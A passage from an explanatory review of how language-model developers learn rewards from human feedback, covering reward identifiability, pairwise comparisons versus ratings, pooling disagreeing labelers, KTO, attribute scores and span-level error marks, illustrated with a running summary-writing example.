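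Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, got better results by leaving out the model of planning. They collected examples of behavior with known goals and trained a network to predict the goal directly from the behavior. They proved that, with enough data, the predictions become as good as the behavior allows. Their system came close to the maximum score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. The main condition is that people behave the same way during training and in later use.

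A developer could try something similar with summaries by planting wrong figures and telling half the participants to care about accuracy and the other half to ignore it. Suppose 70% of the first group and 90% of the second approve a summary with a wrong figure. If a new user then approves such a summary, an initial probability of 0.5 that they care about accuracy falls only to 0.44. These percentages are invented, but an experiment could measure them. Participants with assigned goals would probably check figures more carefully than real users in a hurry, and the method would fail if they did.

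*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes the more general assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner built on this assumption gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought, so a choice made after two minutes of reading would count for more than one made after two seconds. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this family of ideas and thought it would be extremely difficult to put into practice.

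None of these assumptions will be exactly true, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives precisely how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the learner draws false conclusions. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a related result, that the choice formula above leads to the right behavior only if people choose the best option more often than any other. This condition is plausible for the length of a summary but may well be false for a figure that most users don't check.

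### Different rewards that fit the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the same data, even when the model of how people choose is correct and the data are unlimited. By their test, this ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in the intended use.

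Feedback data is often enough to find the best policy even when it can't determine the exact reward function. One reward function might give a summary credit for its opening sentence, and another only when the summary is complete. If both give every complete summary the same total, the same summary is best under both. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the kinds of data they studied are enough to find the best policy, as long as the environment stays fixed. Comparisons without random error are an exception, for reasons that belong in the discussion of ordinal data.

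The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a user writes summaries by hand, which is worth 7 to them, because the model's summaries are usable only half the time. One explanation is that a usable summary is worth 10 and an unusable one 0. Another is that every model summary is worth 5, usable or not. The average is 5 either way, so the two explain the user's choice equally well. If a new model's summaries are usable 90% of the time, their average value rises to 9 under the first explanation, which predicts that the user will switch, but stays at 5 under the second, which predicts that the user won't. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of outcomes change, many kinds of data place essentially no limit on what the learned reward function implies about the affected actions. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on an action's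 outcome as well as the action itself.

More varied data can remove the ambiguity. In the example, a developer could show the user a usable summary and an unusable one and ask which is better. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this research to older work in economics, suggests experiments that observe the same people in different environments. It also shows that a learner can reproduce a person's behavior exactly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, but this reward mixes up what the person values now with what they expect to gain later.

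Absolute judgments can also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that estimate both the average reward of an answer and how much that reward varies. Comparisons can't determine both, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The paper adds two fixed thresholds and uses the probability that an answer exceeds each one. Suppose the rewards follow a bell curve, and 84% of people place a summary above 0 while 50% place it above 1. Then the average and the standard deviation must both be 1.

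Some ambiguity is harmful even in a fixed environment. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the time comes they take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, for people who discount this way, behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. Similarly, a user might ask for thorough summaries when planning the week but choose the short one when their manager is waiting. Metz and colleagues point out that when preferences are subjective and possibly inconsistent, a true reward function might not exist, in which case no amount of feedback could identify it.

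## Comparisons and rankings

Developers usually collect preference data by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale for this, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale has no middle value, so the person has to favor one answer. Ranking several answers at once is a quicker way to get many comparisons.

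### Why developers ask for comparisons

Labelers can compare two outputs without sharing a scale. With scores, one labeler's 7 may be another's 5, and a labeler may become stricter over an afternoon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

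Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against direct comparison in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the first group's numbers into comparisons. For city distances, 46% of these derived comparisons were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. Direct comparisons had lower error and took less time in all seven experiments. If people compared items by scoring each one in their heads, the two methods should have done about equally well, so people probably compare in some other way.

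Comparisons had a smaller advantage over scores in the two tasks most like judging a model's answers, which were rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results. These tasks had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. For taglines, the rate was 29% with comparisons and 31% with scores. For search results, it was 22% with comparisons and 27% with scores. A comparison also gives at most one bit of information, so it is the better choice only if its error is low enough to make up for that.

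### One large gain against two small ones

A plain comparison leaves out how much better the chosen answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can make it impossible to choose the right model. In their example, a developer compares two models on three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a critical error that model B makes, and the developer values this at 100. On each of the other two prompts, model B's style is slightly better, which the developer values at 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 99.6.

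The theorem is that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always pick the developer's preferred model from those available. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, each model being better on one. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They then prefer different models, yet their comparison data are identical, however much they collect. An algorithm given only this data must return the same model to both, so one of them does not get the model they prefer.

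This result concerns a single developer's preferences, so it holds even if people agree about which answers are better. It does require a trade-off between prompts, because if one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that such trade-offs are common in practice. In one DPO training run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the validation prompts they tracked ended higher than it began. This shows that progress was uneven, but not that improving on some prompts made the model worse on others.

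The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer who could choose between whole models would settle the question with one choice, which is also ordinal. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two chat models. A developer could instead ask labelers which of two improvements is bigger. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that rankings of this kind are enough, under reasonable assumptions, to recover a reward function apart from its zero point and unit. The medical example therefore lacks a link between prompts, and numbers are only one way to provide it.

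The strength of a preference also matters within a single prompt if the model's output is uncertain. Suppose a user prefers an accurate three-sentence summary to an accurate five-sentence one, and prefers either to a summary with a wrong figure. One policy always writes the accurate five-sentence summary. Another always writes three sentences but gets a figure wrong 10% of the time. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0 to the user, the second policy is better, with an average of 9 against 8. If they are worth 10, 9.5 and 0, the first policy is better, because the second still averages 9. The user would make the same comparisons in both cases. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to identify the best policy, but comparisons without random error were an exception for this reason.

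### Inferring strength from how often people choose

The Bradley-Terry formula seems to solve this problem, because it connects the size of a preference to how often people act on it. An answer that people choose over another 73% of the time scores 1 point higher, and one they choose 95% of the time scores 2.9 points higher. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, agree that this works in an ideal case, where one person compares the same answers many times and chooses as the formula predicts. A developer could then recover that person's rewards up to a constant.

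The formula assumes that only the difference in reward affects how consistently people choose. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would treat these improvements as equally important. Economists have a similar concern. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a model in which people choose less randomly when the options are easier to compare, so consistent choices can mean that a difference is obvious rather than important.

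Large differences are hard to measure. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because their error rate doesn't fall to zero even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, people pick an option that is 5 points better 94.4% of the time and one that is 10 points better 95.0% of the time. Telling these two rates apart would take thousands of repeated comparisons.

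Preference datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, so the chosen answer has won 100% of its comparisons, and the formula, applied to that pair alone, rates it infinitely better. Reward models avoid this by generalizing across pairs. If the shorter summary won in 73% of many similar pairs, the model learns a difference of about 1. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann et al.) points out that standard RLHF relies entirely on such generalization to learn the strength of preferences. Comparisons therefore carry some information about strength, but using it requires an assumption about why choices vary, because the same 73% could come from people who all slightly prefer short summaries or from a group in which 73% insist on them and 27% can't use them.

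### Asking how much better

Developers can also ask labelers how strongly they prefer an answer, with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Lambert reports that most developers reduce these labels to a plain choice before training. Llama 2's developers added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss, which required a larger score difference for stronger preferences. If the preferred answer is 1 point ahead and the margin for "significantly better" is 3, the loss is 2.13 instead of 0.31, which pushes the scores further apart. Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because it helped less as they scaled up.

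*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this method because developers choose the margins by hand, without a model of how people assign the labels. The paper makes the same objection to multiplying the loss by a number for each label, and to treating each label as a probability (such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest). Its alternative learns cutoffs from the data, so that a score difference between two cutoffs predicts a particular label. The best version had the highest average score in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. On new examples, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. When the researchers fitted cutoffs to reward models trained in the older ways, the best results were 16% and 49%.

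*ResponseRank* found weaker evidence that stated strength helps. It used a dataset in which four people judged each pair and marked their preference as "slight" or "clear". Training on these labels raised a reward model's benchmark score by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Training on how many of the four people agreed raised it by 3.0 points. Four judgments of the same pair are a small set of the repeated comparisons that Bradley-Terry needs, but the level of agreement doesn't separate how strongly each person feels from how many people feel that way.

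Even perfectly reliable labels of this kind wouldn't fully solve the problem in the medical example. They can show that the correction is a bigger improvement than either change in style, but not how many small improvements it is worth.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The researchers assume that an improvement valued at $5 is worth five times as much as one valued at $1, so a developer can add up small improvements and compare the total with a large one. They divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to put everyone on a similar scale. For some of the data, labelers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars.

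The reward model then learns to match the amounts. Its loss for a pair is

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where x is the prompt, y′ is the better answer, y is the worse one and w is the amount. If the labeler would pay 5 and the scores differ by 1, the loss is 16, and it reaches zero when they differ by 5. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such stopping point, because it keeps falling as the difference grows. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate amounts for every prompt and pair of answers, this method always selects the developer's preferred model.

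Researchers collected over 25,000 judgments from five labelers, who reported that each item took roughly 6–10% longer when they also gave an amount for how much better one response was. A version of DPO trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO, which saw only the choices. The amounts must contain a pattern that a model can learn, but this is weaker evidence that they measure importance, because only one of the two models had trained on them. The researchers also argue that Bradley-Terry is wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument doesn't seem to work, because the formula describes random variation in choices about one pair, not how the size of improvements varies across pairs.

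Three experiments tested whether the amounts lead to better models:

- Labelers judged answers to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on amounts was right in 92% of those.
- A reward model provided simulated labels for a larger training run, and training on exact score differences produced a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. The labels had none of the noise of human judgments, so this probably overstates the benefit.
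- With the real amounts, the two methods were almost equal at ranking the preferred answer higher on new pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). When larger amounts counted for more, training on amounts led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences that another language model classified as stylistic, with 55.6% against 66.7%. Its win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary DPO.

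The pattern fits the theory, since the method gives up some style to get the more valuable improvements right. However, the labelers stated prices without paying them. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but their labelers were pricing answers to other people's questions, an unusual thing to buy. Each training item had only one labeler, and agreement on a small shared set was about 67%. The researchers also chose the first experiment's design from several pilots because its results looked promising, which may have inflated the reported results.

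In the running example, a labeler might pay a little to cut two sentences from the summary, but would pay nothing to correct a wrong figure they hadn't noticed. Asking labelers how much they would pay would therefore make that correction look worthless.

### Pooling people who disagree

The discussion so far has been about learning one person's preferences, but developers usually combine comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the identity of the person choosing. It gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training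 makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

The same thing could happen with summaries. Suppose 80% of users prefer a short summary to a detailed one, and the short one is worth 1 point more to each of them. The other 20% need the details, and the short summary is worth either 2 or 10 points less to each of them.

| | Short summary costs the minority 2 | Short summary costs the minority 10 |
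| --- | --- | --- |
| Average benefit of the short summary | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Share choosing it, if nobody makes errors | 80% | 80% |
| Share choosing it, if each person follows Bradley-Terry | 61% | 58% |

If nobody makes errors, both cases produce the same data, even though the short summary is better on average in one and worse in the other. Random errors help only a little to distinguish the cases, because people who lose 2 points already choose the detailed summary 88% of the time and couldn't choose it much more often if they lost 10. A developer who saw the short summary chosen 58% of the time would still conclude that it was better.

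Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers, a standard reward model ranks them by their average chance of winning against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that in general, no method can reliably use such comparisons alone to rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Pooling people's comparisons is safer when their differences are unsystematic. The learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

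The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, a user could help their favorite answer by ranking its closest rival last.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much pooling can cost. They define distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows Bradley-Terry with reliability β. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

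(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. At β = 5, a method can't guarantee more than about 40% of the best average.

Their proof uses a small minority who value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority value the special answer at 0 and all the others at the same small positive amount. The researchers choose the size of the minority so that every comparison splits 50–50 across the population. The data then look like coin flips, so no method can find the special answer, even though it has the highest average utility.

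Some methods do worse than this limit. RLHF does so even without a penalty or cap on drift from the starting model. With a cap, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, for instance when the answers people compare differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. These guarantees cover the worst case, and a real population might be much easier to serve.

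A developer who knows something about each user may not need to give everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, each of which values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both groups the same averages 0.5, but one that answers each group separately can average 1. The researchers also tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The original limit still applies if the available information about users doesn't help predict what they want.

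All of this assumes that the goal is the highest average benefit, which requires measuring different people's benefits on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer might reasonably accept some distortion to avoid doing so.

### Missing reasons and bad options

The record of a choice leaves out the reason for it, which may have little to do with overall quality. Lambert notes that the beginning of an answer can disproportionately affect which one people choose, so a user might pick the three-sentence summary just because it opens well.

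Both answers in a comparison may be bad, and the recorded preference won't show it. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, people could mark two clips as equally good, and the software recorded half a vote for each, so two excellent clips and two terrible ones would get the same record. If people said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data.

A model can still learn from two bad answers if one is better. But suppose a user picks the shorter of two summaries that contain the same wrong figure. The choice can teach the reward model to prefer shorter summaries, but not to score the figure lower. If only the longer summary contains the wrong figure, the same choice counts against both the length and the figure, even if the user noticed only the length.

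Developers can remove some of this ambiguity by building pairs in which they already know why one answer is better. Lambert describes prompting a model once with a constraint and once without it, then labeling the answer that follows the constraint as preferred. The constraint could be a limit of three sentences. To train for accuracy, a developer could take a correct summary, change one figure and label the original as preferred. The developer could then train the reward model on wrong figures without depending on users to notice them.

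## Ratings, approval buttons and scores by attribute

A person giving absolute scores judges each answer by itself, so they can record that two summaries are both unfit to send, which a comparison between the two can't show. The score might be a thumb up or down, a number of stars, a choice on a Likert scale (a short row of numbered options, often five or seven), or the position of a slider. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes absolute formats as more informative than comparisons but harder to collect. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings as metadata.

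Two stars for the five-sentence summary might reflect its length, but they reveal nothing about the unnoticed wrong figure.

### From a score to a loss

The simplest way to train on ratings is regression, in which a reward model learns to predict the number itself. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and used the loss

(σ(f(x, y)) − a)²

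where f(x, y) is the model's raw output for prompt x and answer y, a is the rescaled rating, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On a five-star scale, two stars becomes 0.25. If the model predicts 0.6, the loss is 0.12, and it falls to zero when the prediction reaches 0.25. A slider can use the same loss. Squared error treats all steps on the scale as equal, although a rater may see a much bigger difference between one star and two than between four and five.

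Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suit a reward model trained as a classifier, which predicts the probability of a thumbs-up. It is trained with log loss, as Bradley-Terry models are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on two public datasets, as measured by an existing reward model.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on answers labeled good or bad. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define the loss for one answer as

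good answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (r − z₀)))

bad answer: λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r)))

Here r is the answer's log-ratio from the KL penalty, and the baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting model. The number β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U weight good and bad answers.

Suppose a user gives a summary a thumbs-up, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so the loss is 0.5. If the summary becomes twenty times as probable, r rises to 3 and the loss falls to 0.43. But if the policy has moved so far from the starting model that z₀ is also 3, the loss is 0.5 again. The policy therefore has to make this summary more probable without moving as far from the starting model in general. Computing z₀ exactly is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the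 same batch.

KTO's name refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In their experiments, losses typically counted about 2.25 times as much as gains. KTO keeps the reference point but weights gains and losses equally by default. Changing the weights is mainly useful when one label is much more common than the other. With ten bad answers for every good one, the paper recommends setting the weight on good answers (λ_D) to 10–15 and the weight on bad answers (λ_U) to 1.

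The loss is nearly flat when r is far from z₀, so training largely ignores answers that are very easy or very hard for the policy to fit. This protects the policy from mislabeled examples but can also keep it from learning from difficult but correctly labeled ones.

KTO matched or beat DPO in most of the paper's tests. One model trained on the same dataset with each method solved 53.5% of a set of math problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one answer per prompt. However, the researchers made their labels from preference data by marking each preferred answer good and each rejected answer bad, so one answer was labeled good even if both were terrible. The experiments show that the loss works without pairs, but they don't show how well it works with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. *MR-Align* (2025) has since used KTO to improve factuality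 in reasoning models, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted it to language models that don't write one token at a time.

KTO can also use star ratings if the developer picks a threshold between good and bad. With a threshold of three stars, one-star and two-star summaries count as equally bad unless the developer gives more extreme ratings more weight.

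### What the level of a score adds

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert lists as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models, include ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). A reward model that learns these ratings by regression produces scores that can be read on the same scale, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) contrast these scores with those of their best Bradley-Terry model, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark. A Bradley-Terry score can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

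The same annotators also compared the answers and could choose "Neither response is valid" when both were too bad to rank. The researchers excluded these judgments from training. Regression on ratings could have used these answers, because an answer rated 0 is as usable as any other.

Ratings are coarse, though. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, human raters gave a large share of answers a perfect 7, which leaves no room to rate a better answer higher.

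### Two raters who agree on the order

An absolute score is only meaningful if the rater uses the scale consistently. Suppose Ana and Ben give the same three summaries scores out of five.

| Summary | Ana | Ben | Ana, minus her average | Ben, minus his average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three sentences | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Five sentences | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten sentences | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

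They agree completely about the order, but Ana's favorite gets the same 3 as Ben's least favorite. If each had rated different summaries, a reward model would have learned that these two were equally good. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses two versions of a statistic called the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure consistency and absolute agreement separately. The consistency version ignores differences in level and gives Ana and Ben a perfect 1, while the absolute agreement version includes those differences and gives 0.33.

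Subtracting each rater's average makes the two sets of scores identical. If Ben also spread his ratings more widely, dividing by each rater's standard deviation would remove that difference too. These adjustments work well if Ana and Ben mean the same thing but use different numbers for it.

But perhaps Ana wouldn't send any of these summaries to a manager, while Ben would send all three. Normalizing erases that disagreement, along with the information that an absolute score was supposed to add. Dividing by the standard deviation can hide that Ben cares more about length. If the two raters see different summaries, normalizing can also hide real differences in quality, because a batch of terrible summaries rated 1, 2 and 3 gets the same scores as a batch of good ones rated 3, 4 and 5.

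A developer can have everyone rate some of the same answers to avoid mistaking a bad batch of answers for a strict rater. The shared answers would show that Ana rates two points lower than Ben, but not whether she has higher standards or uses the numbers differently. Defining each point on the scale, for example 4 as "I would send this without changes", would help the developer tell which.

### Noise and disagreement

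Individual raters can be fairly stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar pairs of answers were on a five-point scale, then rate the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. They repeated their overall rating exactly in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. Quality may be harder to rate consistently than similarity.

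Agreement between people varies widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 answers with an average correlation of 0.97. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual ratings had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.49–0.55. Averaging three raters raises that to about 0.74–0.78, so buying more ratings of each answer can be worth the cost. Agreement also depends on the question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *Rating the Raters* (2026) found 0.81 for how respectful an online comment was but 0.54 for what it implied about status.

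High agreement in a published dataset may partly result from its developers removing ratings that disagreed. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.791 in the final data. The developers clarified the guidelines between these points, which probably improved the ratings. But they also kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped about half of all annotations. The dissenting ratings may have been careless or may have come from people with different preferences.

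*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) studied ratings of emotional scenarios and calculated how each person's ratings differed from those of the other raters. These differences had a correlation of 0.66 between two separate halves of the scenarios, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. Filtering or averaging the ratings would treat those stable differences as noise.

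### When ratings contradict comparisons

Bansal and colleagues separately collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers. They converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and checked 500 pairs against the direct comparisons. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

That figure overstates the conflict, because in 45% of the pairs one method favored an answer and the other called the pair equal. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, which is still about a third of those for which both picked a winner. Ordinary disagreement among annotators probably explains part of this, since a fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit for some ties.

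Whether annotators compare answers or rate them separately can also change which qualities they notice. In one case, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating the answers separately penalized that same dense answer for its density and for not following the instructions.

The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected evaluation. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the chosen answers by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who collects comparisons and then evaluates with comparisons may therefore overestimate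 the advantage of comparisons.

The conflict was much smaller in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where differences in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with stated preferences. Annotators rated both answers and then compared them in the same task, and the researchers filtered the data heavily. On one benchmark, a regression model trained on the ratings reached 93.0% accuracy, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch on the comparisons reached 92.7%. Training on ratings first and comparisons second raised accuracy to 93.7%. With careful data collection, the choice between formats seems to matter less than the study by Bansal and colleagues suggests.

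### Confident wording and missed errors

More consistent ratings won't help with errors that raters don't see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material had much less effect.

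The researchers then produced 1,500 more texts, some under hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive. They carefully checked 300 of these themselves. The table shows how often each group found errors, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated source: crowdworkers | Misstated source: researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
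| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so asking people to check isn't enough. The researchers could be wrong too, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 2.2% to 24.6%.

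Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run in either direction, since better answers may sound more confident. But if an assertive tone itself raises ratings, training on those ratings will reward a model for stating a wrong figure firmly.

### Scores for separate qualities

A developer can find out what was wrong with an answer by asking for a separate score on each of several attributes. For example, a user who thinks a five-sentence summary is too long can record this under verbosity without lowering the scores for other attributes. *HelpSteer* (2023) collected ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from about 200 annotators. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three per answer. The *HelpSteer2* reward model outputs five numbers, and training reduces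 the squared error on each.

Some of these scores add little to the others. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and 0.06 with verbosity. Wang and colleagues think correctness mattered more because nearly all the answers were already coherent. Another explanation is that raters form an overall impression and let it influence every score. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed people answers to the wrong prompt. People marked more of these answers as factually incorrect, even though the mismatch shouldn't affect whether the statements in an answer are true.

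Separate scores can also produce false evidence when a user misses an error. A user who overlooks the wrong figure might give the summary 4 out of 4 for correctness, which would teach the reward model that the summary is accurate. A thumbs-down for length carries no information about the figure.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, so someone must also decide how much each quality counts. The *HelpSteer2* researchers used

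0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

because these weights best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark. Suppose the summary gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 for both correctness and coherence. Its total is 6.95. If the rater had noticed the figure and given 2 for correctness, the total would have been 5.35. The verbosity score has no weight, so the complaint about length only counts if it also lowers another score. None of the annotators chose these weights, and a user who needs a short summary for a manager might want very different ones. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone avoids the problem and did slightly better in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, at 93.0% against 92.4% for all five scores, but it leaves the trade-off to each rater.

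### Marks on separate passages

Even a correctness score doesn't show which sentence is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark where answers to factual questions had one of three problems: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each category. The model for factual errors gives each sentence +1 or −1, and this score is multiplied by a weight of 0.5. If it detects a wrong figure in the fourth sentence of a five-sentence summary and no other factual errors, the policy receives −0.5 at the end of that sentence and +0.5 after each of the other four.

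An experiment on toxic language isolated the benefit of feedback that shows where in a text the toxicity occurs. Researchers trained GPT-2 with the same automatic toxicity scorer in two ways, scoring either the whole text once or the change after each sentence. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with whole-text scores and 0.081 with sentence scores.

On the factual questions, the policy trained on marked passages made fewer errors of fact and relevance than one trained on comparisons. People preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with the rest tied. Annotators needed about six minutes per question for either kind of feedback. Wu and colleagues studied long answers, however, and marking errors in a short one could easily take longer than picking a favorite.

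Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. As scored by the reward models, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of passages without relevance errors fell from 64% to 43%. Developers can see this trade-off from marked passages, but they can't tell whether a user would prefer the more factual answers or the more relevant ones.

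A fixed list of categories also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. These three don't cover a tone that would annoy the manager, and they cover a complaint that five sentences is too long only if some of the text is irrelevant or repetitive. The instructions can also leave errors unrecorded. To avoid overlapping marks, annotators didn't have to check the facts in a passage they had already marked as irrelevant. If the wrong figure were in a sentence the summary didn't need, they could correctly mark the sentence as irrelevant without recording that the figure was wrong.

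## Written critiques and how models learn from them

A person writing a critique can use their own words instead of choosing from a developer's list of categories. They can give the reason for a low opinion ("too long"), the place ("the fourth sentence repeats the second") and the remedy ("cut it to three sentences"). They can also add a condition ("only for my manager, I'd like the details myself") or set rules for future answers. A single number can't convey any of this. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques that might both become a reward of 0.8, one describing an answer as redundant but correct and the other describing an answer as compact but full of typos.

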